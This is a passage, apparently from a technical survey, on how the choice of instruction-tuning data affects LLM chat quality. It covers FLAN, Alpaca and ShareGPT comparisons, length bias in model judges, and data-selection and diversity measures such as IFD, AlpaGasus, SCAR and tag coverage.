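The habit does most harm where a model needs to write out its reasoning. The standard BBH prompt includes three worked examples, and the model is supposed to reason through its own problem in the same way before answering. Wang and colleagues also ran a version that asks for the answer directly. After tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA improved from 32.2 to 37.4 on the direct version but fell from 33.0 to 3.3 on the version with reasoning. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the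 direct score dropped too, from 37.1 to 9.4, so something else must have gone wrong as well.

Wang and colleagues suspected that models forget how to reason step by step when the tuning data contains little or no such reasoning. The FLAN V2 results support this. Its responses are even shorter than those of Super-NaturalInstructions, but it includes some step-by-step solutions, and the model trained on it kept a BBH score of 40.8 and improved on GSM from 14.5 to 20.0. Longpre and colleagues had mixed these solutions with plain prompts and prompts containing examples, and found that the mixture improved performance by at least 2% in every setting. A small share of worked solutions may be enough to preserve step-by-step reasoning, but it evidently isn't enough to make a model good at chat. Even the dataset made up entirely of worked reasoning produced a win rate of only 6%.

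### The same prompts with different responses

Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca have the same number of examples and nearly identical prompts, but OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote Alpaca's responses and GPT-4 wrote GPT4-Alpaca's. When Wang and colleagues tuned the same base model on each dataset, its win rate was 21.9% with Alpaca and 63.1% with GPT4-Alpaca. A developer could therefore nearly triple the model's win rate by replacing Alpaca's responses, without fixing any flaws in its prompts.

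GPT-4's responses were also two and a half times as long, at 161.8 tokens against 64.6, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the judge favoured better answers or longer ones. The judge was also GPT-4, which may have favoured responses in its own style. AlpacaEval's reference model in 2023 was text-davinci-003, so the Alpaca model was being compared with the model it had been trained to imitate.

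Tests without a judge suggest a real but much smaller improvement. With GPT-4's responses, the GSM score rose from 9.5 to 16.5, the coding score from 29.9 to 36.6 and MMLU from 45.0 to 46.9. But the score on TyDiQA, which tests reading comprehension in 11 languages, fell from 31.1 to 23.5.

### Prompts unlike those of users

Unlike Alpaca's prompts, most of FLAN's don't look like things a person might ask. More than a year before Llama 2, OpenAI had evidence that this weakens a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers first tuned GPT-3 on responses that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers. For comparison, they tuned the same 175-billion-parameter model on about a million examples from the original FLAN, and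 did the same with the data behind T0.

Human raters then compared the models on prompts from other customers. The FLAN model beat the one trained on 13,000 prompts only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model only 26.8%. The FLAN and T0 models both did about as well as an untuned GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt. The finished InstructGPT, which was also trained with RLHF, beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79%. This is the closest published comparison to the one Meta described without numbers, and the result was the same.

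Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons why large public datasets can train weak chat models. First, public research datasets favor classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of OpenAI customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, they thought it was hard for such datasets to include a wide variety of inputs that real users would care about.

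The comparison favored OpenAI's data because the test prompts came from the same service as most of the training prompts, and many of the raters belonged to the team that had written the responses. It shows only that FLAN's prompts are a poor match for one company's customers, not that they are bad in general. For a chat assistant, though, how well the training prompts match what users ask is most of what matters.

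Research datasets also contain many similarly worded prompts, which is almost inevitable when prompts are made from templates. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) compared each prompt in a dataset with the other prompt most similar to it. The average overlap in wording, measured by BLEU, was 8% in their own collection, which came mostly from ShareGPT, and 61% in a sample of Super-NaturalInstructions of about the same size.

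### Single turns

Nine of the twelve datasets contain only single exchanges. ShareGPT and Baize average a little over three turns per example, and Open Assistant 1 averages 1.6. Training on single exchanges gives a model no examples of follow-up messages such as "make it shorter", which depend on the previous answer. Meta wanted data for dialogue, so the shortage of multi-turn examples alone would have been a reason to look for other sources.

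But it doesn't explain the win rates above. GPT4-Alpaca contains only single-turn conversations and produced a 63.1% win rate, while Baize averages 3.1 turns and did no better than Alpaca. Wang and colleagues didn't test how their models handled longer conversations, so their results may well overstate the quality of the single-turn datasets.

### One source swamping the rest

Adding a large source of short answers to a smaller, better dataset can also make a chat model worse. Wang and colleagues combined the best human-written datasets (FLAN V2, the worked reasoning problems, Dolly and Open Assistant 1) into a mixture of about 250,000 examples. FLAN V2 and the reasoning problems made up 80% of it, and Open Assistant 1 made up 14%. The model trained on Open Assistant 1 alone won 58.1% of its comparisons, but the model trained on the mixture, which had about 215,000 more examples, won 35.0%.

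Results on the other five tests were mixed. Compared with Open Assistant 1 alone, the mixture raised MMLU from 43.3 to 50.2, GSM from 15.0 to 38.5 and TyDiQA from 33.4 to 47.0, but it left BBH unchanged and lowered the coding score from 31.9 to 25.0. Adding ShareGPT, GPT4-Alpaca and Code-Alpaca gave the best average over all six tests, although the larger mixture's 56.5% win rate was still well below the 70.5% for ShareGPT alone. Whether such a mixture underperforms depends on what its developer wants from it.

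These mixtures contained only a small sample of FLAN V2, and a developer who downloads everything gets much more. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) pooled every example from the sources of two later mixtures. The pool was "extremely unbalanced", and most of it came from FLAN and Open Orca, a dataset of OpenAI models' answers to FLAN prompts. *Chasing Random* (2024) limited FLAN to 50 examples per task to stop the most common tasks from dominating, which reduced a collection of millions to 88,000 examples. Training on "millions of public examples" therefore means, by default, training mostly on FLAN.

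### Whether judges just like long answers

Most of the chat results so far depend on GPT-4's judgments, which may have favored longer answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this problem and found that the average number of distinct tokens in each 13-billion-parameter model's responses had a correlation of 0.96 with its AlpacaEval win rate. A program that counted distinct tokens could have produced nearly the same ranking. They doubted that GPT-4 was merely counting tokens, given how well it did at other tasks, but concluded that a model's judgments don't necessarily reflect ability alone. FLAN V2's 3.2% win rate could mean only that the model trained on it gives short answers.

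How much model judges still favor longer responses depends on the judge and the task. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred the longer response, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter one. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), 21 judges showed almost no length bias on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chat questions, though the paper cautions against generalizing from one test. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found the bias in all five 2026 language models it tested as judges.

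In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 news articles. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When they made the models rewrite their summaries to a fixed length, the figure fell to 57%.

The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval is a more direct check on the earlier results. Dubois and colleagues found that it more than doubled the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model against GPT-4 Turbo, from 2.6% to 5.9%, but this was still very low. When they told the model to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate rose only to 2.9%.

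Correcting win rates for length also has problems. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) shows that changing the requested length could still move one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. More importantly, a one-line answer to someone who needed a page is bad because it is short, and removing the effect of length from the score hides part of that failure. Raw win rates probably exaggerate the weakness of models trained on FLAN-style data, and corrected ones may understate it.

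### What happens when lengths are equal

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B on only the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. GPT-4 preferred this model to models trained on all 52,000 examples, on the 1,000 that GPT-3.5 Turbo had rated highest, and on LIMA. It won 46.3% of the comparisons with the LIMA model, lost 28.3%, and tied the rest. However, a judge that favored long answers would have produced the same result, so GPT-4's preference may not mean that the model's answers were better.

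Zhao and colleagues tried several ways to rule out the possibility that the judges were just favoring longer answers. The simplest was a comparison with LIMA, whose training responses are more than twice as long as the 1,000 longest in Alpaca. The models trained on these two sets wrote answers of similar length, yet GPT-4 preferred the Alpaca model. They also prevented the other Alpaca models from ending a response before 150 tokens, which evened out the lengths but didn't change the result. That test is a little unfair, since it forces a model to continue after it has finished answering. A better test used Mistral 7B, where they could even out the lengths by asking for a certain number of paragraphs. The model trained on all of Alpaca then averaged 197 tokens and the one trained on the longest responses averaged 184, but the judges still preferred the model trained on the longest responses.

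Human raters agreed with the judges, preferring the longest-response model to the full-Alpaca model in 71.0% of 425 comparisons. They were told to ignore length, but it's hard to know how well anyone can do that.

The AlpacaEval results may be the most informative. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the model trained on all of Alpaca had a win rate of 2.74%. The model trained on the 1,000 longest responses gave answers about three times as long, but its win rate was only 3.16%. Zhao and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 Turbo criticise and rewrite those 1,000 responses. The model trained on the rewritten responses gave slightly shorter answers, yet its win rate was 6.00%. Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling their evidence against length bias conclusive, but it is hard to see how a preference for longer answers alone could produce these results.

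### Style without ability

The objection also applies to human raters, because an answer can have the right length, structure and tone and still be wrong. Gudibande and colleagues tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from ShareGPT. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated the best model's answers as equal or better around 70% of the time.

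The benchmark results were very different. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. Adding more of the same data didn't help on the other benchmarks either, but using a larger base model did.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the tuned model 81%, compared with 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. Tuning also raised the share of answers with an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. In one example, the tuned model was asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. Like ChatGPT, it gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its answer was completely inaccurate. Crowdworkers without expert knowledge could easily miss the errors.

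The datasets that did best on AlpacaEval, ShareGPT and GPT4-Alpaca, contain answers from admired chatbots, and the judge may have favored responses that resembled those answers. This possibility weakens the evidence for both datasets as much as the evidence against FLAN V2.

But benchmarks can also be biased about length. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the expected few words, so a model that gives long answers can lose marks even when its facts are right. When Gudibande and colleagues tuned the same LLaMA on about 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs from ChatGPT, its score rose to 27. They took this as evidence that imitating ChatGPT on one narrow skill works much better than imitating it on everything. The gain probably also came from practice in giving the kind of answer the test accepts, since 6,000 trivia questions can't add many facts. The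 same effect may partly explain FLAN V2's good MMLU score.

Wang and colleagues disagreed with the bleak conclusion. Because their results varied so much between datasets, they thought imitation data could bring large improvements if it covered a wide range of skills. Their ShareGPT model had gained 7 points on MMLU, whereas Gudibande and colleagues had seen no gain from similar data. The number of example questions in the prompt helps reconcile the two findings. The 7-point gain came with no examples. With five, which is how Gudibande and colleagues ran the test, the gain was 1.3 points. Similarly, the model solved no more coding problems on its first attempt than untuned LLaMA (about 16% for both), although it did better with ten attempts. For knowledge and coding, then, training on ShareGPT mostly helped the model use what it had already learned.

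In mathematics, by contrast, tuning on ShareGPT raised the GSM score from 14.5 to 27.0, even though both models had eight worked examples in the prompt. The score depends only on the final number in each answer, so a confident tone or a longer answer could not have directly raised it.

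## What makes a response good, and how it is scored

Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca have nearly the same prompts, so the gap between the models trained on them must come from the responses. Researchers usually say the better set has higher-quality responses, but "quality" covers at least five properties: correctness, completeness (the response covers everything the prompt asked for), difficulty (the model wouldn't easily have produced it), suitable style, and usefulness for training (a model tuned on it improves).

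A response can have some of these properties and lack others. In Dolly, the response to "What is a bicameral legislature?" is "A legislative body comprised of two separate chambers." This is correct and complete enough for most people. But it isn't difficult, and thousands of responses like it would train a chat model to be terse.

Researchers also define quality differently. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) counts diversity and complexity as part of data quality, whereas Meta's complaint about "diversity and quality" treats diversity as separate. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also keeps diversity separate, but counts an example's influence on the trained model as quality. Necula and colleagues, who found the ratio of response length to prompt length so predictive, defined quality solely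 by usefulness for training.

Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, argue for that last definition because the purpose of training data is to produce a good model. Data that looks excellent to people may be of little use if the trained model is poor. But they also show that a dataset's usefulness depends on the training settings. They tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA and on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses, using 16 combinations of learning rate, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of passes over the data. They list five combinations that made the Alpaca examples look better and two that made LIMA look better. Both datasets did best with 15 passes, while most studies with 1,000 examples use three. At the best settings, the Alpaca examples were arguably ahead, as Zhao and colleagues had reported.

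Measuring usefulness directly takes a training run for every set of examples, and judging 52,002 examples one at a time this way would take far too much computation. Researchers have therefore looked for scores that need less of it.

### Grades from a chatbot

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT grade the accuracy of every response in Alpaca from 0 to 5 and explain each grade. They kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored at least 4.5 and tuned LLaMA on them. Three people then compared the 13-billion-parameter model's responses to 160 prompts with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. By majority vote, the model trained on the smaller set won 63 comparisons, tied 64 and lost 33.

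The improvement seems to have come from removing bad examples rather than from shrinking the dataset. A random sample of 9,000 Alpaca examples produced a worse model than the selected set, and so did random samples of 3,000 or 6,000 from that set. When Chen and colleagues lowered the threshold to 4.0, they kept 39,000 examples, and the advantage over the full dataset mostly disappeared.

ChatGPT's explanations show that its accuracy grades also depended on completeness. When Chen and colleagues applied the same method to Dolly, a definition of a bicameral legislature got a 4.0. ChatGPT described it as accurate and clear but suggested adding more information or examples. Another response listed seven crops grown in California, as a prompt for at least seven required, and also got a 4.0 because California grows many others. A threshold of 4.5 removes both responses. In Alpaca, a list of non-alcoholic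 drinks that included milkshakes twice got a 4.5 and stayed. ChatGPT didn't consistently prefer detail, since "George Washington" got full marks as the name of the first US president.

The filter also changed the mix of tasks. It removed 88% of Alpaca's 718 coding examples, leaving 85, compared with 82% of the dataset as a whole. Chen and colleagues blamed this for their 7-billion-parameter model's weak results in coding. Applying a single quality threshold to a whole dataset can reduce diversity in this way.

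The human study compared the finished models, so it suggests that the filter is useful but doesn't show that people would grade the training examples as ChatGPT did. The grading criterion also mattered. When Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT grade helpfulness instead, the resulting model trained on only about 2,000 examples and still beat the full-Alpaca model on three of four test sets.

### Instruction-Following Difficulty

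Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, scored examples by the loss of the model they planned to train, with no chatbot involved. A high loss on a response can simply mean that the text is hard to predict. To separate this from the difficulty of following the prompt, they calculated the loss twice, with and without the prompt, and divided. For a prompt $Q$ and a response $A$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_N$, the Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) is

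$$\text{IFD}(Q,A) = \frac{L(A \mid Q)}{L(A)} = \frac{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(a_i \mid Q, a_{<i})}{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(a_i \mid a_{<i})}$$

A low score means the prompt makes the response much easier to predict. In one Alpaca example, the task is to identify the emotion in the tweet "I'm so frustrated right now!!", and the response is "Frustration". Without the prompt, the average loss on this response is 6.593, because almost any word could start a text. With the prompt, the loss drops to 0.601, for an IFD of 0.09. In another example, the task is to briefly describe the coronavirus, and the response is a paragraph. Its loss is 0.761 without the prompt and 0.696 with it, for an IFD of 0.91.

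Li, Zhang and colleagues keep examples like the second. They reason that the model can already follow the first prompt and has more to learn from one that barely helps it. However, the coronavirus response begins with the word "Coronavirus", so the first word gives the model the topic even without the prompt. A long response supplies much of its own context, and this alone can raise the score. Suppose a prompt reduces the total loss on a response's opening words by 10 and makes no difference after that. If the loss without the prompt averages 2 per token, the loss on a 10-token response falls from 20 to 10, for a score of 0.5. The same reduction on a 200-token response takes the loss from 400 to 390, for a score of 0.975.

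A high IFD score can also mean that the prompt and response don't belong together. Li, Zhang and colleagues discard examples that score above 1, because the prompt makes the response less likely. But an irrelevant prompt may barely change the loss, giving a score such as 0.98, which would put the example near the top of the ranking. Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) noticed in *SCAR*, a paper mainly about response style, that IFD could give high scores to erroneous examples in crowdsourced coding data. Examples with short prompts can also score high, since short prompts contain less information about the response. Xia and colleagues found that the prompts IFD selected from one large pool averaged only 42 tokens.

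Even so, people preferred the resulting model. Li, Zhang and colleagues first trained LLaMA 7B for one pass on 1,000 varied instruction examples. They used this model to score Alpaca, then trained a fresh LLaMA on the top 5%. In 100 human comparisons with a model trained on all of Alpaca, the top-5% model won 49, tied 25 and lost 26. Against a model trained on the lowest-scoring 5%, it won 87 and lost 5. The result was closer on WizardLM, a dataset of more complex prompts written with ChatGPT's help. There, a model trained on the top 10% won 37 comparisons with the full-data model and lost 31.

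Part of this preference may reflect the kinds of task that IFD selects. In Alpaca, the most common verb and object were "write" and "story" among the top 5% of prompts, and "rewrite" and "sentence" among the bottom 5%. On benchmarks, the model trained on the top 5% scored lower than the full-Alpaca model on MMLU (36.5 against 41.7) but higher on ARC, a set of school science questions (53.9 against 42.7).

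Papers also differ in how they calculate IFD. Li, Hua and colleagues divide the response's perplexity with the prompt by its perplexity without it, where perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. The original formula divides the losses themselves, and the two methods can rank a pair of examples in opposite orders. One Alpaca response quotes the opening line of *Pride and Prejudice* and has a loss of 0.497 without the prompt and 0.026 with it. Another summarizes a conversation about car maintenance and has losses of 1.667 and 0.599. The original formula gives the quotation 0.05 and the summary 0.36, while the perplexity version gives them 0.62 and 0.34.

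### Scores from reward models

Reward models, which developers train to predict people's preferences for RLHF, might seem the obvious way to find responses that people like. Their usual training makes them awkward for this purpose. A reward model gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the score $r(x,y)$, and the standard loss assumes that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

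where $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves all these probabilities unchanged. Training therefore never settles how a good response to one prompt should compare with a good response to another, but data selection depends on exactly that comparison. A high score may reflect something about the prompt that has nothing to do with how well the response answers it.

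Li, Hua and colleagues tried selecting training data with a ranker trained on human preferences, using 10,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers for code and 6,000 preference examples for general questions. In most of their tests, the ranker selected worse data than their own method. They suspected that preferences from many different people were too inconsistent to learn from. This is one experiment with a small ranker, but it shows that a scorer trained on human preferences won't necessarily select useful training data.

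DEITA, another selection method, uses two reward models that learned from proprietary chatbots instead of people. One scores the complexity of the prompt, and the other scores the quality of the response. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, compared DEITA with IFD by using each method to select 10% of GPT4-Alpaca and 10% of WizardLM, then tuning two base models on each selection. Their winning score is wins minus losses against the full-data model, divided by the total number of comparisons, plus 1. DEITA beat the full datasets with scores between 1.08 and 1.14, but IFD scored higher every time, between 1.19 and 1.29.

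### Value as a demonstration

Han and Huang's method, published in April 2026, relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from an example in its prompt. They reasoned that if showing the model one example makes related examples easier, that example should also be good to train on.

For each candidate $a$, they find other examples with similar embeddings, sort these into clusters, and take the most complex prompt from each cluster. These become the probes. They calculate each probe's IFD (the perplexity version) on its own and again with the candidate placed in front of it. The candidate's score is the weighted average of the reductions over its set of probes $B$:

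$$\text{wICI}(a) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \frac{1-\cos(a,b)}{2}\,\Big[\text{IFD}(b) - \text{IFD}(b \mid a)\Big]$$

Here $\cos(a,b)$ is the similarity of the two prompts' embeddings. If a candidate lowers a probe's IFD from 0.8 to 0.7 and their similarity is 0.6, the weight is 0.2 and that probe contributes 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 before averaging. Closer matches get a smaller weight because a near-copy of a probe would make that probe easier without showing that the candidate helps with anything else. When choosing the training set, Han and Huang also skip any candidate too similar to one they have already taken.

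This method had a higher winning score than IFD in three of the four comparisons, but never by more than 0.02. GPT-4.1-mini judged all four, so we don't know whether people would agree. The method's own score probably also favors familiar formats by accident, since a demonstration can make another response easier to predict just by showing the format.

The two scores choose very different examples. In GPT4-Alpaca, only 10.1% of the top tenth by IFD was also in the top tenth by influence (before weighting), about what unrelated rankings would produce. The rankings had a correlation of 0.39 across all of GPT4-Alpaca and 0.26 in WizardLM. Han and Huang say in their abstract that difficulty and influence are negatively correlated, but these correlations are positive. They support the weaker conclusion that difficult examples aren't reliably good demonstrations.

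*Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses demonstrations, but favors the examples that demonstrations fail to help. For each example, the researchers first show the model the most similar other example and measure how much this raises the loss on the response. They take a large increase as a sign of a weakness that training could fix. An example with no close neighbor can also score highly, because its demonstration is irrelevant, and they welcome this as a source of diversity. A wrong response could score highly for the same reason. Llama 2 7B reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 39.5% when trained on the top 1% of Alpaca by this measure, compared with 27.8% when trained on the full dataset.

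### Consistent style

Li, Hua and colleagues asked whether responses train a better model when they are similar in style. They looked at two aspects of style. Linguistic form covers sentence structure, punctuation, layout and linking words. Instructional surprisal is how unexpected a response's content is for its prompt. For example, when asked for a sorting algorithm, GPT-3.5 Turbo reliably suggests a standard one such as merge sort, while people sometimes suggest unusual ones such as Stooge sort.

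To separate the two, the researchers took prompts with human responses from LIMA and had chat models produce two more versions of the responses. In one, the model rewrote the human response, keeping the content but making the form more uniform. In the other, it answered the prompt itself, which also made the content more predictable. They then tuned Llama 3 8B on each version. The table shows how much the responses varied in vocabulary and perplexity (as standard deviations), GPT-4's grades for a sample of responses, and the tuned model's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate.

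| Responses | Vocabulary spread | Perplexity spread | Helpfulness | Correctness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20.5 | 1.53 | 3.86 | 4.14 | 1.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, rewritten | 18.4 | 1.52 | 3.79 | 4.00 | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, own | 16.1 | 0.64 | 3.91 | 4.16 | 5.7% |
| Llama 2 70B, rewritten | 16.5 | 1.45 | 3.89 | 4.11 | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, own | 15.6 | 0.42 | 3.85 | 4.22 | 6.3% |
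| Llama 2 13B, rewritten | 13.6 | 1.19 | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, own | 14.2 | 0.38 | 3.29 | 3.48 | 6.2% |

Rewriting the human responses roughly doubled the win rate but hardly changed their grades. The chat models' own responses produced an even higher win rate. The last row is harder to accept as evidence about quality, because the responses with the lowest grades produced almost the highest win rate. The judge, Llama 3 70B, is a chat model and may have scored answers higher for sounding like a chat model's, whether or not consistency had helped.

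Coding tests are a better check because they don't depend on a judge. A 7-billion-parameter coding model solved 26.6% of problems on its first attempt when trained on human responses from Stack Exchange, and 29.8% when trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's rewrites of them, which GPT-4 graded about the same as the originals. When trained on Llama 2 13B's own responses, which were uniform in style but often wrong, it solved 26.4%. A consistent style seems to help when responses are about equally correct, but it can't make up for incorrect code.

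SCAR is a small ranking model that applies this finding to existing datasets. Li, Hua and colleagues trained it to score a chat model's own response above its rewrite of a human response, and the rewrite above the original. They left out pairs in which GPT-3.5 Turbo gave either response a low quality grade. The base model OLMo 7B reached a win rate of 5.6% when trained on 5,000 examples that SCAR chose from a mixture of 320,000, compared with 3.9% when trained on the full mixture.

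SCAR gives higher scores to responses that resemble one chat model's writing, so a good answer in an unusual style can score poorly. When the researchers trained it on Llama 2 13B's responses without the quality check, it tended to pick examples that were consistent in style but wrong or unhelpful. It helps little if one model wrote the whole dataset, because the style is already uniform. The researchers report agreement with people only for their AlpacaEval judge, which matched human choices 67.5% of the time, slightly more often than people matched each other (65.7%).

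Responses can share a style even when the prompts vary widely. One writer could answer questions about tax, poetry and sorting algorithms with the same tone and layout, and the content would still vary as much as the questions. But if the style varies for no reason visible in the prompt, the model can't predict it, and some of its training goes into imitating differences between authors. The prompts SCAR selected had about as rich a vocabulary as those in the full datasets. The shared style also has to suit an assistant, and the one-word answers in FLAN V2, though equally uniform, don't.

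### When the filter and the judge have the same taste

Chen and colleagues used ChatGPT to choose their training data and GPT-4 to judge most of the results. ChatGPT marked down accurate answers for lacking detail, and the instructions to GPT-4 listed level of detail among the things to rate. If both models give high scores to the same kind of answer, ChatGPT will select examples of it, the tuned model will learn to write it, and GPT-4 will rate the tuned model higher, even if its answers are no more accurate.

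Chen and colleagues also tried Claude 2, from a different company, as the filter. The 8,000 examples it selected still beat the full dataset on three of four test sets. The improvement is therefore less likely to come from a quirk of OpenAI's models, but chatbots from different companies may favor similar responses. Chen and colleagues' human study is stronger evidence, and its results also favored the filtered data. On benchmarks with fixed answers, though, the effect was slight. The 13-billion-parameter model gained less than 0.6 points on three of them and lost 1.8 on MMLU.

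The same objection applies to the other methods to different degrees. SCAR learns from a chat model's style and a chat model's grades, but its coding results come from running programs. IFD doesn't need a chatbot to score examples, and both people and model judges preferred the models it produced. Han and Huang choose their probes with DEITA's complexity scorer, which learned from proprietary chatbots, and they use a chatbot as the judge. But they also report benchmark results. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.2 on GSM when trained on their selection from GPT4-Alpaca, compared with 47.5 when trained on the full dataset.

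Moon and colleagues recommend defining quality as usefulness for training. Quality then no longer depends on how a filter scores the responses, but it still depends on how a judge scores the models trained on them. In their experiments, GPT-4o judged every comparison between LIMA and the longest Alpaca examples.

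## What diversity means, how it is measured and what it does

"Diversity" refers to several different properties, so judgments about it that seem to conflict can both be right. FLAN V2 covers 1,836 tasks, which makes it one of the most diverse instruction datasets by task count. Meta's developers used FLAN, yet complained that third-party data lacked diversity.

A dataset can vary in its tasks (translating, summarising, giving advice), its topics (tax, football, the periodic table) and its wording, meaning how people phrase a request. It can also vary in the vocabulary of its responses and in conversation form, such as the number of turns and whether later messages depend on earlier ones. Ten templates for SNLI add variety in wording but no new task or topic. FLAN V2 has many tasks but little variety in conversation form. A chat log from a programmers' website might contain long, winding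 conversations about only a few topics. These kinds of variety in the training data are separate from how much a trained model's outputs vary when people ask it the same thing repeatedly.

### Average distance

The simplest way to measure variety of meaning is to compare embeddings. If $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the embeddings of the examples in a dataset $X$, their mean pairwise distance is

$$\bar d(X) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\big(1-\cos(x_i,x_j)\big)$$

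Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1 and a distance of 0, so a dataset of near-copies scores close to 0.

The mean distance between examples can be high even when a dataset is very repetitive. Suppose each example is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and the distance between two examples is the gap between their points. One dataset has fifty copies of an example at each end. Of its 4,950 pairs, 2,500 join opposite ends and have a distance of 1, and the rest have a distance of 0, so the mean is 0.505. Another dataset has 100 points spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and its mean distance is 0.340. The first dataset scores higher even though it contains only two distinct examples.

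The same thing happens with real data. For *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each, mostly from a pool of ShareGPT, WizardLM and UltraChat, a large set of conversations generated with ChatGPT. A random sample from the pool had a mean cosine distance of 0.634, and so did a dataset made of 100 examples repeated 100 times each. Yang and colleagues standardised each model's scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval and added them, so that an average model would get 0. Llama 3 8B scored 1.20 after training on the random sample, but −1.35 after training on the repeated examples.

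Other simple measures can also mislead. The average distance from each example to its nearest neighbour drops to almost zero if every example has an exact copy, whether the dataset contains ten distinct examples or 5,000. The type-token ratio, an old measure of vocabulary, is the share of distinct tokens within each example, averaged over the dataset. One example repeated 10,000 times scored 0.887, higher than the random sample's 0.870, because the ratio doesn't compare examples with each other.

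### Tag coverage

Counting tags avoids the problem with repetition, since a second copy of an example adds no new tags. In *#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT tagged each prompt in a collection of open datasets with the intentions behind it. A request for code that also specifies an output format and error handling could get a tag for each of these. ChatGPT was not given a fixed list of tags and produced more than 100,000, many of which meant the same thing. Lu and colleagues dropped tags that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541, then merged different spellings and near-synonyms to reach 6,587. They also merged tags that almost always appeared together.

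If $T(x)$ is the set of tags on example $x$ and $T_{\text{pool}}$ is the set of all tags in the pool, the diversity of a dataset $X$ is its tag coverage:

$$\text{coverage}(X) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{x\in X} T(x)\right|}{|T_{\text{pool}}|}$$

For example, a random 6,000 examples from a pool with 6,398 tags covered 71.9% of them, or about 4,600.

GPT-4 checked a sample of the tags and found that 96.1% of prompts had only correct tags and 86.6% of tags kept the same meaning across prompts. At least two of the three human annotators accepted each of the 40 cases they saw, but the three agreed only moderately about whether tags were correct.

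To test whether coverage matters, Lu and colleagues tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each of several 6,000-example subsets with different coverage. They kept the average number of tags per prompt the same so that the prompts in each subset were about equally complex. MT-Bench scores rose with coverage, though they were nearly flat between 50% and 90% coverage. They show this trend on a graph but don't give a correlation coefficient. They suggest the flat stretch may arise because the measure counts all tags equally. A dataset that already has "software development" gains less from adding "C++ programming" than from adding an unrelated tag, but its coverage rises by the same amount.

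Their best-known result is weaker evidence for diversity. A LLaMA trained on 6,000 examples chosen for both coverage and complexity scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, slightly above a version of Vicuna trained on 125,000 examples (6.39). The chosen prompts averaged 16.6 tags each, compared with about 4.5 in the pool, so complexity could account for much of the result. Coverage also grows with dataset size, so it is a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes.

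### Log-determinant distance

Another approach considers all the similarities in a dataset at once. *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines the similarity of two examples as $L_{ij} = \exp(-\gamma\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2)$, which is 1 for identical examples and approaches 0 as they move apart. The determinant of the matrix $L$ corresponds to the volume that the examples span. For two examples with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$, which falls from 0.75 when $s$ is 0.5 to 0.19 when $s$ is 0.9, and to zero when the examples are identical.

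The log-determinant distance compares this with the determinant for a reference dataset $R$ of the same size, made of random points on a sphere:

$$\text{LDD}(X) = \frac{1}{N}\log\frac{\det(R)}{\det(L)}$$

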